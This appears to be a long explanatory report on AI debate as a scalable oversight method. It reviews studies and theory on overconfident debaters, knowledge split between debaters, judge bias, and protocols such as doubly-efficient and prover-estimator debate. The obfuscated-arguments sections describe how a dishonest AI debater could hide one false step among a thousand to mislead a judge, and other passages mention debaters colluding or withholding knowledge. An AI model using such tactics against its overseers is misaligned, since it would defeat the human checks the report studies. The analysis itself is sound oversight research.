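The scores of single models indicate how often a debater does not know the answer. Most of the benefit of debate came from having several answers, and on average the discussion reduced that benefit somewhat. Results were similar with a larger model. But debate beat voting in some cases, such as when the researchers gave the models different professional roles for medical questions (84.2% against 82.4%).

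Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why discussion alone might not help. In their model, each agent puts a weight on every possible answer and gives an answer with probability proportional to that answer's weight. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent it saw give that answer, including itself.

For example, suppose five agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of the five answers will be right. Each agent's weights then average 6 and 4, and its chance of being right is still 60%. In general, if an agent has total weight *A*, a share *p* of it on the right answer, and sees *n* answers from agents who are right with the same average probability *p*, its expected share after the round is

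(*pA* + *pn*) / (*A* + *n*) = *p*.

In any one debate an agent may become more or less accurate, but the expected change is zero. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

The result depends on two assumptions. The other agents must be, on average, as likely to be right as the agent itself, and every agent must count answers while ignoring the reasons given for them. The second assumption largely determines the result. If right answers came with more convincing reasons, and agents gave those answers more weight, *p* would rise. Irving and colleagues hope for this advantage when they say that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Only experiments can show whether truth has this advantage, since the theorem assumes it doesn't.

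Choi and colleagues report that the average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. The arithmetic results with Qwen2.5-7B fit this prediction less well. A single agent was right 81% of the time, and a vote among five was right 99% of the time. After two rounds in which all the agents saw one another's answers, the vote's accuracy fell to 76%, and after five rounds it was 67%.

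Discussion should make the vote somewhat less accurate, because it makes the agents' errors more alike and a vote works by cancelling errors that differ. In the five-agent example, the vote is right 68.3% of the time on the first answers and 66.7% of the time after one round of discussion, even though each agent is still right 60% of the time. But the drop in arithmetic is far larger, and it leaves the group less accurate than one agent working alone. The discussion probably made individual agents worse at arithmetic, which the theorem does not account for.

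For a vote to work, the right answer must be more likely than any single wrong one. If each of the five agents were right 40% of the time and otherwise gave the same wrong answer, a vote would be right only 32% of the time, and adding more such agents would lower its accuracy further. Neither voting nor discussion can correct a group whose members mostly hold the same false belief.

The researchers also tried fixing an agent's answer for the rest of the debate once it was correct. After five rounds, the average score rose from 70.8% to 82.9%. They present this as an upper limit because the method requires an answer key. The limit is generous because the method also keeps lucky guesses. A model guessing blindly among four options would be right at least once in six attempts 82% of the time.

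They came closer to a usable method with two rules. Under one, agents kept an answer that matched the previous majority. Under the other, agents adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both rules improved on ordinary debate, averaging about 75 to 76%, but this is still slightly below the plain vote. Both would also make a shared misconception harder to correct.

### Debaters who both expect to win

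An uninformed debater could limit the damage by recognising that its case is weak. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* tested whether models do this. Ten language models took part in 60 debates on six policy motions. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, both models privately stated their chance of winning, from 0 to 100. The researchers then repeated the experiment with two copies of the same model on opposite sides.

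| Average stated chance of winning | After opening | After rebuttal | After closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Two copies, each told its chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Two copies, each able to see the other's estimate | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% |

Every debate has one winner and one loser, so debaters' estimates of their chances of winning would average 50% if they were accurate. The average started well above 50% in three of the four conditions and rose in all four.

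In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides gave a final estimate of 75% or more for their own chance of winning. The researchers call this a mathematical impossibility, which is slightly too strong for a single debate. Each model gave its final estimate after writing its own closing speech but before seeing its opponent's, so two reasonable debaters could both be somewhat hopeful. But such differences in information cannot raise reasonable debaters' average estimate over many debates above 50%, let alone to 83%. This argument does not depend on who won, which matters because the AI judges in the study often disagreed with one another and gave different verdicts on identical debates.

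The models resemble people in this respect. The researchers cite earlier work on American college debaters, who put their chance of winning at 65% on average, although their estimates varied much more than the models' did. Telling each model to consider why its opponent might win limited the rise in confidence during the debate to about three points, from 67.0% to 70.1%.

The study measured the debaters' confidence in winning, not whether they lacked facts, because the policy motions had no settled answers. That confidence can be misplaced even when a debater's facts are right. The third row of the table comes closest to imposed uncertainty, since the researchers told both copies that neither had an advantage. The models accepted this at first but then grew more confident, although their only new information was their own speeches and those of an equal opponent. A debater whose confidence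 grows in this way will seldom judge that admitting ignorance is its best move, even under rules that reward it.

Researchers could use forecasting questions to test whether debaters' confidence matches the truth. Before an election, two debaters can know the polls but not the result, so researchers don't have to hide the answer from them. After the votes are counted, researchers can score the probabilities the debaters stated and compare the judge's estimates from before and after the debate. If her estimates moved closer to the outcomes over many such questions, the debaters would have told her something useful despite not knowing the answers, but if she became more certain without becoming more accurate, her score would get worse.

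## When each debater holds part of the answer

A town has ordered bolts from one supplier and nuts from another to repair its bridge. Each batch has either a metric or an imperial thread, with equal probability and independently of the other. A contractor has opened the box of bolts, and a taxpayers' association has opened the box of nuts. The council wants to know whether to send the order back, and the answer is yes exactly when the two threads differ.

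If we write 0 for metric and 1 for imperial, the answer depends only on whether two bits differ. Computer scientists call this a parity problem. The two debaters together know the answer, but a contractor who finds either metric or imperial bolts still puts the chance of a mismatch at 50%, so neither side can tell whether its own evidence helps it.

When each debater holds part of the answer, even the weaker form of the informed-advocate assumption fails. One of the two would gain from revealing the answer, but that debater does not know it would gain. Unlike in shared ignorance, the debaters have all the necessary facts between them.

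### Why both boxes stay shut

Suppose the contractor must argue that the threads match, and the association must argue that they differ. The two sides speak in turn, and either can open its box in front of the council. The council is naive and tosses a coin if the evidence leaves it undecided.

If the contractor opens its box first, the association knows the answer. Half the time the threads differ, and the association opens its own box and wins. The other half of the time, it keeps its box shut and the council tosses a coin. Opening first therefore cuts the contractor's chance of winning from 50% to 25%. The same is true for the association, so neither opens first and the council is right only half the time.

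A sceptical council would treat the second debater's shut box as an admission. The first debater to open its box would then win half the time, the same as if it stayed silent, so opening the box would neither help nor hurt it.

The council can solve the problem by ordering both sides to open their boxes together. Before either side has seen the other's box, each expects to win half the time whatever happens, so neither has a reason to resist. Once one side has seen what the other holds, half the time it has a reason to refuse.

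### Which facts a market can combine

Financial markets have a similar problem when no trader knows what a security is worth but the traders could work it out together. Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, asked when trading combines their knowledge. In the simpler of his two models, traders take turns revising a public forecast. Once the security's true value is revealed, each trader is paid the amount by which each of their revisions improved the forecast's score. Unlike debaters, who are rewarded for winning, these traders are rewarded for making the forecast more accurate.

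Even so, they can get stuck on a parity problem. Ostrovsky's example, taken from Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), has the same structure as the bolts and nuts. Every trader forecasts 50% whatever they have seen, so the traders learn nothing from each other's honest forecasts, however often they repeat them.

Ostrovsky calls a security non-separable if, under some starting probabilities, every trader expects the same value whatever they have observed, and that value may be wrong. All other securities are separable. He proves that in every equilibrium, the price of a separable security approaches the value implied by the traders' combined information. For a non-separable security, there are starting probabilities and an equilibrium in which the price does not approach that value.

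Many useful quantities are separable, including any sum of numbers that the traders hold separately and anything that only rises, or only falls, as such a sum increases. The brittle steel example is separable because the bridge fails if the steel turns brittle at a temperature above the lowest the valley reaches. A trader who learns that the steel turns brittle at an unusually high temperature knows that failure has become more likely, whatever the weather in the valley. In the bolts example, what one fact implies about failure depends entirely on the other fact.

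The parity problem also depends on the exact starting probabilities. Suppose the nuts have a 60% chance of being metric. A trader who has seen metric bolts forecasts a 40% chance of a mismatch, and one who has seen imperial bolts forecasts 60%. The forecast therefore reveals which bolts the trader saw, and a trader who has seen the nuts can work out the answer. Ostrovsky notes that honest announcements would pool the information after almost any small change to the starting probabilities. He leaves open whether strategic traders would always pool it too.

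The change also helps opposed debaters, but less. A contractor with metric bolts now opens its box, because the council will then lean towards a match, and the association can overturn this only if the nuts are imperial. A contractor with imperial bolts keeps its box shut, and the council tosses a coin. The council is therefore right 75% of the time. A 51% chance of metric nuts would be enough to achieve this if the council always picks the likelier answer, however small the margin.

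Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, show that separability can disappear after small changes in what the traders know. But if traders can buy further signals, markets can pool information about nearly all securities as the price of a signal falls. In the bridge example, this would be like letting each side pay to look into the other's box. However, Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) found, in theory and in an experiment with prediction markets, that information about separable securities may stay scattered when traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike ambiguity. The opening price, set by someone uninformed, then affects how much information the market pools.

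### A geometric measure of what a second model adds

*Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* (Young, 2026) gives a formula for how much two AI models gain by debating when they know different things. The formula compares debate with reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a single model learns by judging its own answers against written principles.

In this setup, every possible answer is a point in a space with many dimensions. Each model's knowledge is a subspace, such as a line or a plane through the origin, and the model can give only answers that lie in it. An answer's score is how far it goes in the direction of *w*, an arrow of length 1. If all answers are at distance 1 from the origin, the best score a model can reach alone is the length of the perpendicular projection of *w* onto its subspace.

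Let *K* be the better model's score. The other model may add directions at right angles to everything the better one knows. The length of *w*'s shadow on these new directions is the private information value, η. Young takes the score of a debate to be the length of *w*'s shadow on the two subspaces combined. By Pythagoras's theorem this is √(*K*² + η²), so the gain from debate is

√(*K*² + η²) − *K*.

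For a model that scores 0.6 alone, the formula gives the following gains.

| Private information value, η | Score with debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.608 | 0.008 |
| 0.3 | 0.671 | 0.071 |
| 0.6 | 0.849 | 0.249 |
| 0.8 | 1.000 | 0.400 |

The last row is the maximum because *w* has length 1. When η is small, the gain is about η²/(2*K*), so halving the private knowledge cuts the gain to a quarter. When η is much larger than *K*, the gain is close to η. The curve between the two is smooth, with no point where debate suddenly becomes worthwhile, although Young calls the change a phase transition.

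Adding more debaters brings diminishing returns. Three extra models that each add new knowledge with η = 0.3 raise a score of 0.6 by 0.071, then 0.064, then 0.059. Young suggests adding debaters until the next gain is smaller than the cost of running another model.

The formula follows from definitions that already contain the main conclusion. Young writes that at equilibrium a debate can reach any answer that either model can represent, but does not derive this from how the debaters would play. The claim is also too weak to support the formula. If a debate could reach only those answers, its best score would be the better model's own score, and the gain would always be zero. The whole gain comes from combined answers that neither model can represent alone, and the bolts and nuts example casts doubt on whether rivals would build such answers together.

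### Two copies of one model

If the two models have the same subspace, η is zero and so is the gain from debate. Young calls this same-corpus equivalence and concludes that a debate between models trained on identical data achieves no more than one model criticising itself. Irving and colleagues suggested a debate between two copies of one model, which on Young's account would bring no gain.

The label is broader than the mathematics supports. The result requires identical subspaces, and Young acknowledges that random differences between training runs are enough to make subspaces differ. Two models trained separately on the same data may therefore not meet the condition, although two copies with the same weights do.

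The more serious problem is that Young assumes a judge who scores every answer perfectly. A single model can never mislead her, and a second one is useful only for the knowledge it adds. With a weak judge, an opponent can also be useful by exposing an error or producing evidence that the other side left out, even if both debaters know the same things. In the pairings where Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped, the critic was a copy of the model it criticised. Young's corollary does not rule this out, since it compares debate with the best a single model can do under a perfect judge, but for the same reason it is little help in deciding whether to use two copies of one model before a weak judge.

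Young lists the assumption of a perfect judge as a limitation. Young adds that a poor judge might fail to recognise a better answer that only one debater knows, or a combined answer when the debaters produce one.

### Knowledge on one side or on both

Young divides the possible cases into three regimes:

- **Shared knowledge:** the best answer is available to both models, and debate adds nothing.
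- **One-sided knowledge:** one debater knows the better answer and the other does not. Young says that debate then helps.
- **Compositional knowledge:** the best answer combines something from each model, as with the bolts and nuts. Young says that debate can help, depending on its rules.

The second claim conflicts with Young's measure, which compares the debate with the better debater working alone. If one debater knows the best answer, its score alone equals the debate's score, and the gain is zero. In practice debate could still be worthwhile, because a real judge, unlike the perfect judge in Young's model, may not know which debater to consult.

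Young's example of one-sided knowledge actually belongs to the third regime. The space has three directions, which can be called loads, steel and climate. Model A knows about loads and steel, model B knows about loads and climate, and the best answer draws equally on steel and climate. Each model alone scores 1/√2 (about 0.71), and the two together score 1, a gain of 0.29. Young states that model A reveals the best answer at equilibrium, but half of that answer is about climate, which A cannot represent, so A cannot reveal it. Young also uses this construction to suggest that debate can elicit latent knowledge.

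For compositional knowledge, Young replaces the original score with one that counts only the weaker of two ingredients, one from each model. Each model alone then scores zero, which is closer to the parity problem. Model A proposes an answer containing its ingredient, and model B adds its own. Together the two models can achieve what neither can alone, but B is improving A's answer rather than attacking it. A debater rewarded only for beating A would need some other reason to improve A's answer.

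### When the wish to win prevents cooperation

Young also studies what happens when each debater can either contribute its knowledge or argue only for its own position. The joint answer scores *R* if both contribute, *P* if both argue only for their own positions, and *S* if only one contributes, where *R* > *P* > *S*. Each debater receives the joint answer's score, plus a bonus λ if it argues only for its own position.

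Take *R* = 1, *P* = 0.6 and *S* = 0.2, and let the first debater move before the second.

- With a bonus of 0.3, the second debater responds to a contribution with its own, since 1 is more than 0.2 + 0.3. The first therefore compares 1 with the 0.9 it would get if both argued for themselves, and contributes.
- With a bonus of 0.5, the second would still return a contribution. But the first now gets 1.1 if both argue for themselves, so it does not offer one.
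- With a bonus of 0.9, neither would contribute, whatever the other did.

Cooperation stops when λ exceeds *R* − *P*, which is 0.4 here. Young concludes that getting debaters to combine their knowledge may require weaker competitive incentives than those designed for oversight, or cooperation instead of competition.

These payoffs are not zero-sum. When both debaters contribute, both gain from the better answer, and the size of the bonus only determines whether something else outweighs that shared interest. Debaters in a zero-sum debate have no such shared interest, so we can't use the threshold to determine how much competition that kind of debate can tolerate. The threshold describes a joint project with some rivalry, and it may apply to a team of AI systems with a common goal and individual rewards.

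The bolts and nuts example is a better guide to the zero-sum case, where debaters stay silent for a different reason. The contractor keeps its box shut because opening it would let the association choose whether to complete the answer. The contractor would lose no bonus by opening it.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Whatever the faults of Young's formula, two models can combine knowledge only if they know different things. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how different language models are. They compared how often two models agree with how often they would agree if their mistakes were unrelated:

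similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on 64% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so they will agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, their similarity is 0.28. A value of 0 means their mistakes overlap no more than chance would predict, and 1 is the maximum. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

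Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy on two difficult sets of questions, and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. If the trend has continued in newer models, choosing debaters from two companies may add less new knowledge than expected.

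Differences between models were useful when one trained another. Using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, researchers trained the larger model in each pair on the smaller one's answers. The larger model improved more when the two were less alike, even after allowing for the difference in their accuracy. The small model got some questions right that the large model got wrong even when trained on the true answers. After training on the small model's answers, the large model answered 42% of these questions correctly, so it had gained some knowledge it previously lacked.

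Young presents the geometric model as an explanation of these findings. The findings are consistent with it but do not test it, because Goel and colleagues left debate to future work. In their training experiments, the small model was not competing with the large one and had no incentive to withhold information. The experiments also do not show that differences between the models caused the improvement, since nobody yet knows how to make one model less similar to another without also changing its abilities.

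AI judges raise a related problem. When Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark other models' answers without an answer key, every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers right, compared with 67% for a much larger Llama model. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small model got 41% right and the larger one 51%. A debater whose knowledge differs from the judge's may therefore have the hardest time persuading her, even though that debater may have the most to teach her.

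The more two debaters' knowledge differs, the more each can contribute, but the harder it is for them to check each other. If the association says that the nuts are imperial without opening its box, the contractor, who has never seen them, cannot tell whether this is true. The council can avoid this problem by insisting on seeing the nuts, but a judge who relies on the opposing debater to catch false statements cannot.

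### Sellers who each know their own product

Divided knowledge causes problems even when every sender knows which answer its own part supports. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026) studies a market in which each of two sellers observes only the quality of its own product. A buyer can choose either product or neither. She gains 1 from a good product and loses 1 from a bad one, while each seller wants only to be chosen. The sellers announce in advance how their signals will depend on quality, as in the earlier models of tests chosen before anyone knows the result.

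Suppose each furnace on sale is equally likely to be good or bad, independently of the other, and the buyer tosses a coin to choose between equally promising sellers. If both sellers report honestly, each makes a sale 37.5% of the time, because it always sells when only its own furnace is good and sells half the time when both are. Now suppose the first seller always says "good". Its report carries no information, so the buyer still thinks its furnace has a 50% chance of being good. When the second seller reports a bad furnace, the buyer is indifferent between buying the first one and buying nothing, and by assumption she buys it. The first seller now makes a sale 50% of the time, so honesty by both is not an equilibrium.

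Honesty survives if two good furnaces are common enough. Let *x* be the probability that both are good, *y* the probability that only the first is, and *z* the probability that only the second is. If the buyer chooses the first seller with probability *p* in a tie, both sellers report honestly in equilibrium exactly when

*px* ≥ *y* and (1 − *p*)*x* ≥ *z*.

A seller that gives the same report for good and bad furnaces loses the sale to a rival whose furnace is certainly good. If the rival's furnace is often good, these lost sales outweigh the extra sales of bad furnaces.

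The buyer can do better by committing to a rule before the sellers choose their signals. In the simplest version, she buys from the first seller with a probability equal to her belief that only its furnace is good, plus *p* times her belief that both are. She does the same for the second seller, with 1 − *p* in place of *p*, and otherwise buys nothing. If *p* is one half, the seller that always says "good" is back at 37.5%, no better off than an honest one. Teja and colleagues prove that under such a rule, honesty is an equilibrium for any starting probabilities that make every combination of qualities possible. In that equilibrium, the buyer gets the highest payoff any rule could give her.

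A judge in AI debate could likewise commit to rewarding debaters in proportion to her belief, so that a small advantage would not win the whole reward. But she would have to form accurate beliefs and keep to the rule even when the evidence favoured one side, which a naive judge might not manage. The rule also depends on each seller's quality mattering separately to the buyer. It would not make the contractor open its box first, because metric bolts alone do not change the council's belief.

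### Opposed and cooperating debaters

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, compare opposition and cooperation directly. Their debaters must learn how the judge decides from her verdicts over many rounds. In each round one debater, the proposer, answers a yes-or-no question and argues for its answer, and the responder argues against it. Both debaters then see the verdict but never the true answer. A mistake is a wrong answer by the proposer, whoever wins the debate.

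Earlier theories have each debater minimise its losses in the worst case. Lechner and colleagues show that this gives the responder no guidance. A proposer with a right answer and the right arguments can win every debate, so every responder has the same worst case, even one that never tries to refute anything. In one of their examples, such a responder lets a wrong answer stand for ever with probability one quarter. If the responder instead minimises its regret, which counts only the losses it could have avoided, the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5, however long the debates continue.

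Minimising regret does not always prevent frequent mistakes. Another example contains one special question, whose answer the verdict always reveals, and an unlimited number of ordinary questions, whose answer is always no. On each new ordinary question, the proposer must choose between two arguments, with no way to know which one can be refuted. If the environment keeps asking the special question, opposed debaters that minimise their worst-case regret can make mistakes in half of all rounds on average, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake in total.

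The gap is less damaging to opposition than it looks, because the example shows that the regret objective permits a foolish strategy, not that opposition forces the debaters to adopt one. The opposed proposer in the proof guesses again each time it faces the special question, although it could have learned the answer from the first verdict. This does not raise its worst-case regret, because a run of ordinary questions could make any proposer lose half of its debates anyway. A proposer that remembered the answer would have the same worst-case regret but would make at most one mistake on these questions.

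One weakness of cooperation is that it depends heavily on the judge. With a perfect judge, the best cooperating debaters might need to make *d* mistakes. If the judge decides *k* rounds wrongly, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to *k* times *d*. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, by contrast, each wrong label eventually adds only about one mistake.

Lechner and colleagues also treat the cooperating debaters as a single learner that wants to answer correctly, but debate is meant for models that may not want this. Although cooperation lets honest debaters combine what they know, dishonest debaters who shared a reward could collude on a lie. Making them compete gives them a reason to expose each other.

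Debaters can share information first and compete afterwards. If the contractor and the association had to exchange the contents of their boxes before the debate began, both would know the answer, and the guarantee for informed senders would apply. Someone training AI debaters can do this with documents by giving each debater everything the other has found. Knowledge a model acquired in training is harder to share, and a debater that expects to compete later has a reason to withhold its part. If the contractor learned about the nuts but concealed what it knew about the bolts, only the contractor would know whether they fitted.

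## Debaters who know an answer is wrong but cannot find the flaw

A judge may end up believing a false answer even when both debaters have all the same documents and know the answer is false. Suppose a simulation has convinced both debaters that a bridge design will fail. The debater defending the design uses a 1,000-step calculation to argue that the bridge will stand. Its opponent knows at least one step must be wrong, but neither debater knows which.

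Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). In tests with human debaters and judges, they had found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find.

### One flaw in 1,000 steps

Suppose the judge can check any single step of a 1,000-step calculation perfectly but has time for only ten. If one step is wrong and she picks at random, she has a 1% chance of finding it. She would have to check 500 steps to have an even chance. She also learns very little from finding nothing wrong. If she starts out thinking the calculation is equally likely to be sound or to have one flaw, ten successful checks raise her confidence that it is sound from 50% to 50.3%.

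The number of flaws matters more than the length of the argument. If at least 100 of the 1,000 steps had to be wrong for the conclusion to be false, checking ten steps at random would find an error about 65% of the time.

A debater can build an argument with one hidden flaw without knowing where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic. Let *F* be the false claim that the bridge is safe. The debater picks a statement *A* that has a 50% chance of being true, and asserts both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". If *A* is false, the first assertion is wrong. If *A* is true, the second is wrong, because *F* is false. So exactly one assertion is wrong, and a debater who cannot tell whether *A* is true cannot tell which one.

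The debater can then split each assertion again. To defend *A*, it picks another uncertain statement *B* and asserts "if *B*, then *A*" and "if (if *B*, then *A*), then *A*". When *A* is true, both assertions are true. When *A* is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on *B*. After ten rounds of splitting, the argument has 1,024 statements, of which exactly one is false.

The debater looks for a relevant sub-claim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. It argues for that sub-claim and repeats the process until it is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support its answer.

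The honest debater can truthfully reply, "One of these steps is wrong, but I don't know which." But a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound calculation, and the judge can hardly tell the two cases apart, because 99.9% of the steps in the flawed calculation are also correct. If she accepts the objection, no long argument can win. If she rejects it, the obfuscated argument wins 99% of the time when she checks ten steps.

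The judge could require the objector to find the flaw and treat failure as evidence that there is none. That makes sense only if a competent debater would have found any flaw that existed. The debater with the sound calculation may be unable to persuade her of this, either because it is not true or because the debater knows it only from long experience with similar problems.

### Prime factors and icebergs

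Barnes and Christiano's simplest case concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a cryptography challenge. The question is whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater runs a quick test showing that it does, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims that no prime factor lies below *X* and none lies above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false. But it would have to be able to factor RSA-2048 to be sure which one was false each time the dishonest debater divided the range again, and that ability would break a widely used form of encryption.

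They did not expect this case to defeat debate in practice. The honest debater could probably explain that a mistake in a short proof is much easier to find than a factor of an enormous number. The judge could then treat the failure to find a mistake as evidence for the proof, without giving the dishonest argument the same benefit.

Their physics cases are more worrying. The questions were about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The judges had passed a critical reasoning test but got at least one easy physics question wrong. Barnes and Christiano report that, as far as they could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. At the early branching points, it was unclear which half of the argument contained the mistake.

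The honest arguments looked much the same. Two of them already contained around 30 claims each when the researchers had written out less than half. Where these arguments ended, the debaters' probabilities differed by at most a few percentage points, such as 96% against nearly 100%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, a requirement the researchers thought was probably unreasonable.

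This evidence comes from a handful of questions, and the people who found the flaws hard to locate were mostly those who had run the experiments. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was "Not systematically". The cases make it plausible that obfuscation is a general tactic, but they do not show how often it would work against a fresh and well-trained opponent.

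### Knowing where to point

Obfuscated arguments show that the informed-advocate assumption is too weak. The proof that opposed senders reveal the truth relies on a sender who would gain from correcting the receiver both knowing the state and being able to prove it. The honest debater in the bridge case knows the verdict but cannot prove it. A debater must also either have a proof short enough for the judge to check or know where its opponent's argument goes wrong.

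Irving and colleagues avoided the difficulty by giving the debaters unlimited computing power, so the honest debater could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that real debaters could deal with a huge argument by examining a small part of it. They concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw if the argument were wrong, either because the argument is small or because it would take many flaws to overturn it. Later work tries to relax this limit by changing what the debaters have to do.

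### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, fix the procedure for reaching the answer before the debate starts. The procedure is a set of instructions, some of which call for a human judgement. In its simplest version, the debate has three steps:

1. Alice carries out the procedure and writes down every step.
2. Bob either accepts her record or names one step as wrong.
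3. The judge checks only that step.

Bob can find a mistake by running the same procedure and looking for the first place where his record differs from Alice's. Where a step calls for human judgement, he has to predict what a human would say. An honest debater therefore needs enough time to run the whole procedure and must predict human judgement accurately at every step. It then wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge needs a fixed number of human judgements however long the procedure is.

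This prevents the dishonest debater from relying on steps that nobody can check. To argue that RSA-2048 has no factors, it would have to write out every division it claims to have tried, and there would be far too many to write.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, use the same idea to count how much of a debate the judge has to read. In a computation of about a million logic gates (2²⁰), Alice writes down the output of every gate and Bob names one that is wrong. The judge reads 23 bits: 20 to learn which gate Bob means and 3 for that gate's output and two inputs. The debaters in this model are all-powerful, so the result concerns the judge's time and not what a limited debater must know. A limited Bob could not supply the 20 bits that locate the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

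Doubly-efficient debate, a method introduced in 2023, works only for arguments that a debater can write out in full and a patient human could check line by line. For example, a debater that had written a large program would have to document how and why every part of it worked. If the debater must also come up with the solution, the theory assumes that the honest side already has one and an argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption that AI systems can accurately predict human judgement on any question may be too strong. They leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough.

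### When human judgement varies

People often disagree, so the 2023 paper also treats each human judgement as random, with some fixed probability of a "yes". In one example, the debaters review studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study because of a flaw in its method, and says that 75% of human raters would agree that the flaw exists. Bob can challenge this claim, in which case the judge polls raters and compares the result with Alice's figure.

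The procedure needs a definite answer at each step before it can continue, so Alice and Bob each supply a random number without seeing the other's. The two numbers together determine whether the answer is "yes" or "no", using the probability Alice stated. As long as either Alice or Bob is honest, the other cannot bias the result.

Small misstatements can still add up. Suppose a conclusion depends on 1,000 steps and every rater would approve every step. If Alice states each approval rate as 99.9%, the chance that all 1,000 steps pass falls to 37%, even though no poll of reasonable size would detect the misstatement at any one step. The guarantee therefore requires that the chance of a final "yes" shift by at most *K*δ when every probability shifts by at most δ.

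The number of ratings needed grows with *K*². When a conclusion needs all 1,000 steps, *K* is about 1,000 and its square is a million, so the judge would do better to check every step. The method saves effort only if *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is about 32 here. With the constants in the published protocol, even *K* = 1 would require roughly 20 million ratings of the disputed step. The theorem describes how the number of ratings grows as arguments get longer, and does not imply that such a debate would need few of them.

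### An opponent who only has to give odds

The prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, which lets a debater win by expressing reasonable doubt, also lets Bob oppose an argument without finding its flaw. Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator. Let *d* be the number of levels of subclaims and ρ a number, at least 1, that measures how fragile an argument may be. The debate runs as follows:

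1. Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is. A random draw with Bob's probability comes out "true" or "false". If it matches Alice's answer, she receives 1/ρ^(*d*+1).
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
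4. A random draw from these probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, which implies a verdict *v* on the claim above them (1 for true, 0 for false).
5. If *p* is the probability Bob gave that claim earlier, Alice's reward is proportional to *v* − *p* if she said "too low", to *p* − *v* if she said "too high", and is zero if she said "about right".
6. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 5 repeat for it.
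7. At the bottom level, a human judges the final claim, and this judgement takes the place of the random draw.

The game is zero-sum. Alice earns reward by catching Bob contradicting himself or, at the last level, contradicting a human. The rewards in step 5 grow by a factor of ρ at each level, so an honest Alice can still come out ahead if Bob gets away with inconsistent probabilities early on and she catches him later.

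In the argument with 1,024 statements, Bob knows that the bridge is unsafe, so he gives the claim that it is safe a probability of zero. Alice has said it is safe, so she gets no first reward. She then presents two subclaims, and Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Every draw now contains one false subclaim, so the implied verdict is always "false", which agrees with his earlier zero. This time, the payoff calculation includes his statement that one of the steps is wrong.

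Ten levels down, Bob gives the final statement a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being true. If Alice says this is too low, she gains 1/1,024 when the statement is true and loses 1,023/1,024 when it is false. Since she does not know which statement is false, her expected gain is zero.

Now suppose the bridge is safe and all 1,024 statements are true, but a dishonest Bob gives the same probabilities. Alice can say "too low" at the bottom with complete confidence and gain 1/1,024 every time. Honest debaters therefore score higher than obfuscating ones, but the difference is so small that noticing it would take on the order of 1,000 debates.

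### What the stability condition requires

The guarantee for honest provers excludes arguments like this one in order to make the difference larger. A breakdown into subclaims is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. A conclusion that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10, because a single error in an unknown subclaim is enough to overturn it.

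A majority is more stable. Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works. About 50 of those 200 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If a random 50 are wrong, each of the 200 has a one-in-four chance of being wrong, so the conclusion can be certain to fail only if individual studies fail about a quarter of the time. This gives ρ = 4 for any number of studies with the same two-thirds majority.

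Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about the protocol:

- **Completeness:** if Alice has a ρ-stable breakdown and can answer every subclaim in it correctly, she can expect at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) against any Bob.
- **Soundness:** whatever Alice does, some Bob can hold her average payoff to at most the share of questions she answers correctly, multiplied by 1/ρ^(*d*+1), plus a small amount η.

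A prover that is always right can thus earn at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), while one that is always wrong can earn at most η. Soundness does not require stability, so a fragile argument can make an honest Alice lose the debate but does not help a dishonest one. The result also means that an honest opponent, Bob, only needs to give probabilities that Alice cannot beat on average, even if he cannot find the flaw.

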